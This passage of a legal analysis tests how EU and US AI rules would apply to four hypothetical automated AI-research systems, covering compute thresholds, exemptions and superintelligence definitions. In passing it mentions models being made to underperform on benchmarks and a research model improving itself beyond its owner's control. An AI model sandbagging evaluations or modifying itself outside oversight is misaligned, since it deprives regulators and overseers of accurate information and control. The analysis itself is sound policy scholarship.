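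The Commission has not committed to this interpretation. It assesses models on training compute, benchmark scores and anything else that affects their capabilities. Version A would rank near the bottom on an average over many subjects but at the top on a benchmark of AI research. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it used designation, which allows it to consider autonomy and impact, than if it argued that Version A had qualified automatically.

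### How a company can contest the status

A company that notifies the Commission can argue at the same time that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks, but it has to prove this. The Commission recommends supplying actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's design and training. It accepts only arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting a company's arguments, it must send the company a draft decision and hear its reply.

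Version B's owner has a better argument than most companies above the threshold, because its model fails at nearly everything the leading models can do. But Version B used 31 times the threshold compute, and the Commission treats the size of the excess as evidence. The owner would also have to explain why being the world's best at AI research is not a high-impact capability.

Timing is also a difficulty, because the owner must present its arguments with the notification, which was due before the model was narrowed. If the owner already planned to narrow the model, it could forecast the result. If it decided later, the Commission's guidelines provide no other occasion to contest a status that came from the compute threshold. The guidelines do let a company whose model the Commission has designated ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

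The owner might accept that Version B has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk because it never leaves the company. The definition requires a risk that can spread across the value chain, and nobody builds on Version B or buys it. The Commission could answer that the risk spreads through the models that Version B helps to create. It has also ruled out arguments based on a company's own safety measures, and keeping a model in-house looks very much like one.

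The duties continue to apply while a company contests the status. If the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

### Whether a model used in-house is "on the market"

The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a company's use of its own system can count. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available for the first time on the EU market, by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

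The Act covers a model only if it is placed on the market, so the test system's owner can argue that its model is not covered because it has not supplied it to anyone. The drafters included "own use" only for systems, which suggests that they left it out for models deliberately.

Recital 97 weakens this argument. When a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties do not apply if the company uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", according to the next sentence of the recital as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

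The European Commission combined these statements in its questions and answers on general-purpose models. A model inside its owner's working system counts as being on the market unless it meets all three of these conditions:

- The company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others.
- Its use does not affect people's rights.
- It does not have systemic risk.

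On that view, Version B's owner cannot rely on the exception for internal use. The later guidelines are a little less clear, because they list use in essential internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, but the example omits the condition about systemic risk.

Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), the fullest legal analysis of whether the Act covers internal use, considers the question open but leans towards yes. His main argument is that a model needs an interface, access to files and computers, and permission to run code to do research, and these make it part of an AI system. Once the owner's staff start using that system in the EU, the owner has put it into service, and recital 97 treats the model inside as being on the market. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics that even an online demo of their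 work can count as an AI system.

Pistillo also argues more directly that using a model in one's own business could amount to placing it on the market, if "commercial activity" means the same in the AI Act as in other EU rules. The Commission's guide to EU product rules interprets the term as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law expressly includes use in a trader's own business. He gives this argument less weight because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

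He adds that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's internal systems that run on weaker, specialised models but not those that run on its most capable ones. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the same analysis, likewise concludes that putting a model into a working system brings it within the Act.

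The argument's weakness is that it depends on a recital, which cannot override the wording of an article. Pistillo himself relies on that principle to reject a generous interpretation of another recital, on research. The owner could use it against recital 97, arguing that a model does not enter the market merely because a recital treats it as if it had. The word "relevant" also helps the owner, because the relevant obligations might be only those that arise when a model is actually supplied to somebody else. The owner has the better case on the articles alone, but the Commission enforces these rules, so the owner would probably have to comply or persuade the EU's courts that the Commission was wrong.

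Version A has systemic risk only if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it. If neither applies, the exception for internal processes might help the owner, provided that AI research is not "essential" to its products. The owner could argue that its chatbot would keep answering customers if Version A were switched off. The Commission could reply that the company sells new models every few months and could not build the next one without Version A. This argument gets stronger as the company replaces its human researchers, so the exception is least useful to the companies that have automated the most research.

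Location also matters. If an American company runs Version B in California and only its American staff use it, there is no "own use in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, and Pistillo thinks this could cover research results that a company sends to its European staff. But the provision does not mention general-purpose models, and their providers' duties still depend on placing the model on the EU market. The Commission might argue that research in California is essential to a product sold in Paris. The guidelines do not specify where the internal process must take place.

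Version B's owner can rely on the argument about internal use only if it never released the original general model. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, Version B is still the same model as that original. If the owner sold the original in Europe, the model is already on the market, and the owner must keep assessing its risks throughout its life.

### Models used for research before release

The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this exclusion would cover Version A indefinitely, because its owner uses the model for research and never intends to release it.

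The drafters were more likely thinking of unfinished models that a company is still studying and improving. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used solely for these purposes before release, and "before" suggests that a release is coming. Version A, by contrast, is a finished tool that does research on other models. Even if the exclusion is read literally, it ends once the model is on the market. If internal use can count as placing the model on the market, the exclusion doesn't help the owner, so this argument depends on the one about internal use.

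Article 2(8) contains a related exclusion for research, testing or development "regarding" AI systems or models before they are put into service or placed on the market. It covers both the company's work in building Version A and Version A's work on an unreleased successor. But Version A itself is already in service, and according to Pistillo, the article does not exempt a system after its first use, whether inside or outside the company. He notes that it is still unclear which stages of development the exclusion covers. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

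### Does an automated researcher qualify for the research exemption?

Article 2(6) entirely excludes from the Act models and systems, along with their output, that are specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific ...". Version A seems to fit this description exactly, because its owner built it to do research and it cannot do anything else.

The scope of the research exemption is unclear because the Act does not define "scientific" research. Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, also undefined, which is exempt only until the resulting system or model goes into service or on sale. At least one other EU law, the chemicals regulation REACH, does define research in its operative provisions, although Wyber (2026) writes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that none does. Pistillo uses REACH as a guide because it also separates scientific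 from product-oriented work.

In REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions, using less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means developing a product or improving a substance or its production, for example by scaling up a process in a pilot plant. Pistillo takes two tests from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose. In AI, he would count interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, as scientific, along with the study of small models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Developing a training method that fixes weaknesses in current systems, or a way to get more out of the same chips, would be product-oriented.

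The limit on scale used for chemicals is hard to apply to AI. A one-tonne limit makes sense when the danger comes from exposure to a substance, but a project can be very large and still be scientific research, as the Large Hadron Collider is. Purpose is a better test, though Pistillo acknowledges that it can be unclear. For example, Version A might discover and publish a new way for models to learn, and its owner might build a product on it two years later.

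That later product should not disqualify Version A on its own. University research often ends up in products, and hardly any research would be exempt if eventual commercial use were enough to lose the exemption. The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on why somebody developed the system and put it into service. An AI company that builds an automated researcher to make its next models better and cheaper intends to make a product from the start. A public institute that ran the same model to study how neural networks learn, and published everything, would have a strong claim to the exemption.

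Recital 159 of the EU's data protection law instead interprets scientific research broadly, including technological development, applied research and privately funded research. An AI company's laboratory would probably fit that description. But the AI Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and that distinction would lose much of its meaning if "scientific" covered all of this, so REACH is the closer comparison. This could change, as Wyber reports that the Commission has proposed a definition of scientific research for the data protection law, which could become a reference point for other EU legislation. Interoperable Europe also records requests for clearer guidance on the AI Act's research exemptions.

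The exemption also requires science to be the model's sole purpose, which is an obstacle for a company. If its owner uses Version A both to study the inner workings of models and to cut the cost of training a chatbot, science is not its only purpose. To keep the exemption, the owner would have to give up the model's most profitable use. Version A therefore probably fails to qualify under Article 2(6) when an AI company owns it.

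Version B has an even weaker case for the exemption. About 97% of its training went into a general model, so it is hard to argue that the company developed it specifically for research. This is somewhat uncertain because the article refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether a general model could fall outside the Act when it is part of a system built only for science. The question matters for existing research agents such as The AI Scientist, which are specialised software around a general model.

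Whether the use of Version D counts as science also depends on its owner. A company that uses the model to design medicines for sale is doing product-oriented work, while a university that uses it to study how molecules bind to proteins is doing science.

An exemption for Version A would not cover its successors, even though Article 2(6) mentions "output". If the company sold a chatbot that Version A had designed, the chatbot would be a new product with its own purpose, and the ordinary rules would apply to it.

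### The high-risk rules

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which do not require generality and do cover a company's own use, so they could in principle apply to Versions C and D. But whether they apply depends on what a system is for. Annex III lists sensitive areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice, but not AI research or drug design. The other high-risk category covers AI in certain listed products, mostly as a safety component. That list includes toys, lifts and medical devices, but not medicines.

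A research system could still become high-risk if it were also used to manage people. If it directed a team and rated its members' performance, it might fall under the Act's employment category. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk rules to linked AI agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the work among Version C's ten models would not avoid the rules. The test system is not used to manage people.

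The rules would also take effect late. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for the Annex III areas to December 2027, and the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### Results for the four versions

These results assume that a commercial AI company, or a drug company for Version D, uses the system in-house in the EU.

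| Version | Systemic-risk status | Effect of keeping it in-house | Do the safety duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not presumed; possible through its capabilities or designation | May avoid even the ordinary model duties if its research is not essential to the owner's products | Probably only after designation |
| B | Presumed, at 31 times the threshold | No exception, in the Commission's view | Probably yes |
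| C | Not available, because no component is general-purpose | Makes no difference | No |
| D | Not available unless the Commission first shows that it is general-purpose | Makes no difference | Probably not |

Versions A and B do the same research and could do the same harm. Version B's owner has to report its model because of the compute used to train abilities the model no longer has. Version A's owner doesn't have to report, so the Commission would have to find out about that model some other way.

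## Compute thresholds in US law and how training compute is counted

California and New York determine which large AI models to regulate partly by training compute. Both states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Whether a model exceeds the threshold can depend on which operations its developer has to count. The most detailed counting rules are in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, while each state law has a single sentence on the subject.

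### How to estimate training compute

The Commission's annex offers two methods. One starts from the design of the model and uses the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per training token, which put Version A at about 5×10^24 FLOP. One of Version C's ten models might have 4 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4×10^9) × (3.3×10^12) ≈ 7.9×10^22 FLOP.

The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the formula should include only the active parameters.

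The other method calculates compute from the hardware. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the number of seconds each chip ran, its peak speed and the share of that speed the training run achieved. If Version A's developer ran 10,000 chips for 1.26 million seconds (about two weeks), each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, the result is again about 5×10^24 FLOP.

The Commission accepts any method that the company judges accurate to within 30%. Version A would stay below 10^25 FLOP even if its true figure were 30% higher. The same increase would put the Version C model at 1.03×10^23 FLOP, just over the criterion for a general-purpose model, so its developer could honestly report a total below the criterion when the true total was slightly above it.

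### What the Commission counts and leaves out

For the 10^23 criterion, the Commission has a company count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, but for the systemic-risk threshold, the company counts nearly all compute that adds to the model's capabilities.

| Counted towards the systemic-risk threshold | Left out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and any further training | Evaluations and other diagnostic tests |
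| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs |
| | Research that helps only through lessons people learn from it |

The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the developer discards the data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

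In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a larger "parent" model. Suppose that 2 trillion of Version A's 12 trillion tokens came from an unpublished data set written by a general model with a trillion parameters. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so the data cost

2 × 10^12 × (2×10^12) = 4×10^24 FLOP.

Version A's total would rise to 9×10^24 FLOP, still under 10^25. If the company had generated 5 trillion tokens and kept only 2 trillion, generating the data alone would have taken 10^25 FLOP, and Version A would be over the threshold. In both cases, the company leaves out the compute used to train the parent, which might have been 3×10^26 FLOP. A specialist model can therefore get much of its skill from a very large model and still have a small compute total.

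The Commission's exclusion for research compute may not cover automated research. It applies to compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training. If Version A runs the experiments, draws the lessons and designs its successor, no human has learnt anything, so the exclusion, read literally, does not apply. The general rule would then require the company to count every experiment that contributed to the successor's capabilities. The Commission probably did not intend this, since it was describing how laboratories worked in 2025, and it says that its list of exclusions may change.

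The training compute for each of Version C's ten models is counted separately because software connects the models without merging their weights. If the company merged the weights into one model, it would have to add the ten amounts together. If some of the ten only scored the others' work during training, the company could also describe them as auxiliary models and exclude their compute from the others' totals.

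### Compute spent running the system

Running a finished model, which developers call inference, also takes computation, but this generally does not count as training compute. The Commission bases this exclusion on recital 111 of the AI Act, which covers activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". The two state laws count only computing for training and later modifications.

The omission matters because an automated researcher can get more done by running more copies for longer. Version A uses about 1.4×10^11 FLOP to produce a token. If its owner runs 100,000 copies for a year (about 3.15×10^7 seconds), each producing 100 tokens a second, they use

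(1.4×10^11) × 10^5 × 100 × (3.15×10^7) ≈ 4.4×10^25 FLOP.

That is almost nine times the compute that trained Version A, whose training total remains 5×10^24. The owner could double the number of copies every month without approaching any threshold. Each Version C model, with 4 billion parameters, needs less than a sixteenth as much computation per token as Version A.

Compute used to run a model can count as training compute if the output is used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and its parameters are adjusted towards the attempts that scored well. California and New York both name reinforcement learning in their counting rules, and the attempts are a necessary part of it. Suppose Version A's owner also kept the private records of a year's research and used them for further training. The Commission could treat the records as synthetic data and add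 4.4×10^25 FLOP to the total, which would put Version A well over the EU threshold. The owner could answer that it ran the copies to do research and that the training data was a by-product, a case the annex doesn't address.

### The California and New York definitions

*California SB 53* (2025), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state opened its registration portal for developers in November 2026. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's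 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

The amendment replaced New York's definitions with California's, so the two laws now use the same words. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A "foundation model" is an AI model that meets all three of these conditions:

- It is "trained on a broad data set".
- It is "designed for generality of output".
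- It is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A large amount of training compute is therefore necessary for a model to be covered by either law, but it is not sufficient. A specialist model trained with 10^28 operations would be outside both laws if it was not a foundation model.

The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an existing foundation model. The laws don't mention synthetic data, evaluations or distillation. The words "shall include" leave room for other items, so a regulator might argue for adding the compute used to generate synthetic data, but unlike the Commission, it would have no published rule to rely on.

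Many of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An independent company that uses Version B, its only model, in-house might have no revenue, so it could be a frontier developer without being a large one. Investors could cover the training cost, which would be roughly $430 million at $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4×10^14 FLOP per second.

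### Would a narrow model be a foundation model?

Version A uses a twentieth of the threshold compute, so neither law covers it. To see how much the foundation-model conditions matter, suppose its developer used 25 times as much compute as Version A needed, or about 1.25×10^26 FLOP, and got a stronger but equally narrow research system.

The enlarged Version A would easily meet the third condition. The test in EU law is whether a model can already perform a wide range of tasks competently, whereas a foundation model need only be *adaptable* to them. Version A writes code and technical prose, and a developer could probably fine-tune it to write accounting software or explain engineering standards. Its data set is certainly large, but "broad" may mean varied, and code, mathematics and technical text leave out most of what people write about.

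The owner's best argument would be about design, because "designed for generality of output" depends on what the developer set out to make, and this developer set out to make a specialist. The training plan, choice of data and internal tests would all support that. A regulator could reply that the condition is about output, and that a model able to write any program, proof or paper has general output even if every request comes from one field. That reading is possible, but almost any language model would then meet the condition easily, so the condition would add little to the other two.

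In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a three-part definition of a foundation model for the AI Act that was almost identical to California's. The accompanying text favours the owner, because it excluded models developed for a narrower set of applications that could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The EU later adopted the term "general-purpose AI model" instead. The proposal doesn't bind an American court, and the enlarged Version A might be adaptable enough to fall outside that exclusion. Still, the owner has a better chance of escaping California's definition than the one the EU adopted, because California's expressly includes purpose as a condition.

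### Version B after specialisation

Version B's training compute, 3.1×10^26 FLOP, is about three times the threshold. The general model it came from was already a frontier model before the specialised training began. The owner became a "frontier developer" by training that general model, and the definition has no provision for losing that status.

It is harder to say whether Version B itself is still a frontier model, but both laws probably cover it. Two of the conditions concern how developers trained and designed the model, and 97% of the compute went into a general one. Both laws also treat "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" much like a new frontier model, and that phrase describes Version B well. Its owner would argue that the design changed and that the final product has neither general output nor much adaptability. The case for coverage is stronger if further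 training could bring back Version B's old skills.

If another company did the specialised training on a model it obtained from the original developer, a regulator could still classify the result as a frontier model by adding that company's 10^25 FLOP to the original 3×10^26. But the company would not be a frontier developer, because the definition requires the *person* to have used, or to intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and the company would have used only a tenth of that. The EU's one-third rule gives the same answer by a different calculation, but the Commission can treat its rule as indicative, while California and New York have written theirs into statute.

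### Counting Version C as one model

In the EU, Version C is a system made of ten models. The US definitions are broader. They define an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based *system*" that infers how to produce outputs from its inputs. Ten models joined by software fit that description, so a regulator could treat Version C as a single model and add up the compute of all ten. The total would be 8×10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold, so Version C would still be outside both laws.

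The argument could change the outcome for a larger system of the same kind. If each of its ten models took 2×10^25 FLOP to train, none would exceed the threshold alone, but their combined 2×10^26 FLOP would. The owner would answer that the rest of the statute uses "model" in the ordinary sense, for instance when it defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter in a frontier model. Even if the regulator won on this point, it would still have to show that somebody designed the combined system for general output.

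Models that share a base model raise a different problem. Suppose a developer spends 9×10^25 FLOP on a base model, makes ten copies and gives each another 5×10^24 of specialised training. Each copy's total is 9.5×10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, but the base and all ten copies together total 1.4×10^26, which is above it. The counting rule covers later modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", which could include the training of all ten copies. The more natural reading includes only the changes that led to the model in question, since training one copy does nothing for the others. The developer would probably stay below the threshold in California, although the EU's lifecycle rule could treat the base and its copies as one model.

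### Results under both laws

| Version | Compute as a share of 10^26 FLOP | Foundation model? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | Doubtful, mainly because of its design | No |
| B | 310% | Probably, because of its origin | Probably yes |
| C | 0.08% for each model, 0.8% in all | Probably not | No |
| D | 1% | Almost certainly not | No |

Version D would remain outside both laws even with a thousand times the training compute, because its developer trained it on molecules, designed it to produce molecules and could adapt it to little else.

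To be covered by New York's RAISE Act, a model must also be "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If Version B's owner trained it in Texas and ran it only in California, the act would not apply, but it would if staff in a Manhattan office began using the model. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

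New York's original definition began with "an artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that compute costs also had to exceed $100 million. The model did not have to be a foundation model, so Version B would have qualified regardless of its lost generality.

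The original bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At $2 a chip-hour, Version A's training would cost about $7 million, so a variant of Version A trained to imitate Version B would have counted as a frontier model with a twentieth of the usual compute. The 2026 amendment made the law easier for companies to follow in both states, but it removed this provision, which was the only part of the definition that could cover a small, specialized model distilled from a large one.

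By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department's task is to make "frontier model" apply to foundation models at the frontier, and the review does not include the definition of "foundation model". The department could recommend a lower compute threshold, but the law would still cover a narrow model only if it met the three conditions in the definition of "foundation model".

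The legislature anticipated part of the gap, finding that foundation models that are developed by smaller companies or are behind the frontier might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. This finding covers only foundation models. The Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but only the legislature can change the statutory definitions.

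### The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. It told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from developers of powerful models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty was to apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer used "primarily biological sequence data". President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so it is now relevant only as an example of how to draft a threshold for a single field.

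Version D used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the biological threshold. It would have met the condition if it designs proteins and was trained mostly on protein sequences. If it instead designs small-molecule drugs and was trained on chemical structures, which are not biological sequences, the general threshold would have applied, and Version D used only 1% of that amount. For a model trained on both kinds of data, the result could depend on whether "primarily" is measured by files, tokens or training time.

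The order's reporting duties were for "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by broad training data, use across a wide range of contexts and at least tens of billions of parameters. A protein model trained with 10^23 FLOP would rarely fit that description, but the interim provision required reports for "any model" above the stated amounts of compute. If a model also had to be broad, the biological clause would have applied to almost nothing, so the better reading is that the specific thresholds temporarily replaced the general definition.

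On that reading, the developer would have had to report Version B even after it lost its general skills, but not Versions A and C. There was no lower threshold for AI research models, and one based on training data would be hard to write. Biological sequences look unlike most training data, so a developer knows whether it is using them. Version A was trained on code, mathematics and technical text, which developers also routinely use to train general models. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP for models trained mainly on code would cover Version A, but also ordinary programming assistants.

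The order also required companies to report computing clusters, regardless of what models they had trained, if the clusters had fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI. This requirement could have revealed a company with enough hardware to run very large numbers of automated researchers. It would not have covered the 10,000 chips that trained Version A, because their combined peak is 10^19 operations per second.

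### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is the most suitable measure available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud-computing providers can help check it. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold also spares small companies and most academics.

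A benchmark has few of these advantages. A developer can run one only after building the model, can train the model for the test, and may be able to make it underperform. Heim and Koessler's reasons also closely match the criteria for California's annual review. Heim and Koessler think compute should trigger notification and further scrutiny, though they do not claim that it measures danger. In their view, the results of that scrutiny should determine which precautions a company takes.

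This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a second stage of testing can release the developer of a large but safe model from heavier duties. But it doesn't help when a dangerous model falls below the threshold. Version A never reaches the second stage, and its owner has no duty to tell anyone that it exists. Heim and Koessler were writing about general-purpose models, for which size and danger tend to go together, and their argument is much weaker for specialized models.

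### The case against relying on it

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) disputes the correlation between compute and risk, which she argues is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She also argues that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Better data, better methods and extra work after the main training run can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute.

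One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the six-FLOP rule, training Falcon's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Training Llama's 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took 7×10^23, less than a fifth as much. A threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model. Hooker recommends adjusting thresholds as models change and using them together with other measures of risk.

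Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that efficiency gains help the largest developers too. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a better algorithm lets small developers reach an existing capability while letting those with the most compute go beyond it. A threshold can therefore still identify the developers likely to find a new danger first. This supports using thresholds for early warning, but not for regulating every system with a particular dangerous capability, because the compute needed for that capability keeps falling.

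Developers have increasingly improved results by letting models work longer on each problem. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that if this continues at deployment, it could derail governance by training-compute thresholds. He distinguishes it from inference that developers use inside training, for example to produce better examples for the next model. The Commission's annex already counts some of the inference used in training. Running Version A's 100,000 copies is inference at deployment, so even a careful count of training compute will exclude it.

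### How much compute a capability needs

Recent models support part of Hooker's argument. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its general model V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. That is roughly a sixth of the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a further-trained version of V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. R1 was far less capable than the best human researchers, but it shows that a developer could get this level of technical skill with less compute than Version A uses.

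Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training after the main run.

A model's size is only loosely related to its training compute. The Commission's annex includes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5×10^22 FLOP to train, and another with 600 million that took 1.3×10^23. The smaller model used more compute because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

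Progress in algorithms could close the compute gap between Versions A and B fairly quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Version B used 62 times as much compute as Version A, which is about six halvings. If research skill followed the same trend, a developer could match Version B with Version A's compute after about four years, with a range of two and a half to seven. An automated researcher might shorten that time.

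Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain came from changes that help most at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Progress for small models has been far slower than the usual estimates imply. This gives reason to doubt the projection and makes Version C, with its ten small models, less plausible than Version A.

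Research can also be cheap once a capable model exists. Anthropic's agents spent about $18,000 on computing in the supervision project of April 2026. At $2 a chip-hour, that would buy around 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the California threshold. The agents ran on a general model that had presumably taken vastly more compute to train, so the result is little evidence of how small a research model could be. But it shows that a model's training compute is a poor guide to the cost of using it.

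The EU threshold already covers more models than its drafters expected. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Raising the threshold would relieve developers of ordinary general models of the obligations it triggers and leave Version A even further below it.

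Lowering the compute threshold would not isolate Version A either, because any threshold low enough to cover it would also have covered Meta's Llama 3 70B, a general chatbot model from 2024. Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters as Version A and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, its training took 6.3×10^24 FLOP, a quarter more than Version A's.

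## US statutory definitions of AGI and superintelligence

Version A escapes the compute thresholds because it is small. A definition that describes a system's capabilities could avoid this weakness. Members of Congress have proposed several such definitions for AGI and for superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, but none of them is law. Congress has enacted a provision about AGI in a defence act, but it left the term undefined. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models but not AGI or superintelligence.

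### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. To be "artificial superintelligence" under the bill, AI must have all of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

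- It can operate autonomously for long stretches in "open-ended environments" and pursue "broad objectives".
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It might be able to alter or improve itself, without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

Version A probably meets the autonomy condition. Machine-learning research is open-ended because nobody knows at the start which experiments a project will need, and "make the next model better" is a fairly broad objective even though it concerns one field.

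There is a good case that Version A also meets the condition on self-modification, because it can invent a better training method and apply it to a copy of its own weights. The bill refers to what AI could "potentially" do, so a rule against self-modification would not remove the capacity. The owner might still object that Version A only designs successors and that staff approve every change, but the word "potentially" weakens that objection.

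Version A fails on breadth because "most" means a majority of everything people do with their minds, and research is a small part of that. Dividing research into dozens of tasks makes less difference here than under the EU AI Act, which requires only "a wide range" of tasks. Version A could therefore improve itself beyond its owner's control, the danger the bill describes, without being superintelligence under the bill.

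The words "can easily be modified" create more doubt about Version B. If a few days of further training would restore its general skills, and those skills matched people's at most cognitive tasks, Version B would count as superintelligence even before that training, provided it met the other conditions. Its owner would want evidence that the skills were hard to restore.

The same words also strengthen the argument that a machine able to build AGI is already AGI. That argument fails under the OpenAI Charter because the Charter's definition is in the present tense. If Version A could give itself legal, medical and commercial skills in a night of training, it would be easy to modify in the necessary way. Training a separate legal model would not clearly count, because Version A itself would not change. Few people would call a training run of several months easy.

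Version C fails on breadth for the same reason as Version A, and its ten small models would probably be harder to broaden. Version D lacks breadth and cannot improve itself.

### What the bill would require of developers

Under the bill, the Department of Energy would assess how close the tested systems were to superintelligence, as the bill defines it, and prepare options for the government, including "potential nationalization". The bill would not impose any duty on a company specifically for having built superintelligence.

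Developers' duties depend on another term, "advanced artificial intelligence system", which the bill defines as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the state laws, the bill does not also require broad training data or a general design. It therefore covers Version B, however many skills that version has lost, and the enlarged version of Version A, trained with 1.25×10^26 operations, whose status in California is doubtful. Version A itself, like Versions C and D, is far below the threshold.

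The bill has an unusual definition of "computing power", which includes the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI. A regulator might argue for counting the computation that Version A uses while it works. If its owner ran 100,000 copies, using 4.4×10^25 FLOP a year, the total would pass the threshold after

(10^26 − 5×10^24) / (4.4×10^25) ≈ 2.2 years.

That argument would probably fail because an advanced system must be "trained using" that much computing power, and running a finished model does not train it.

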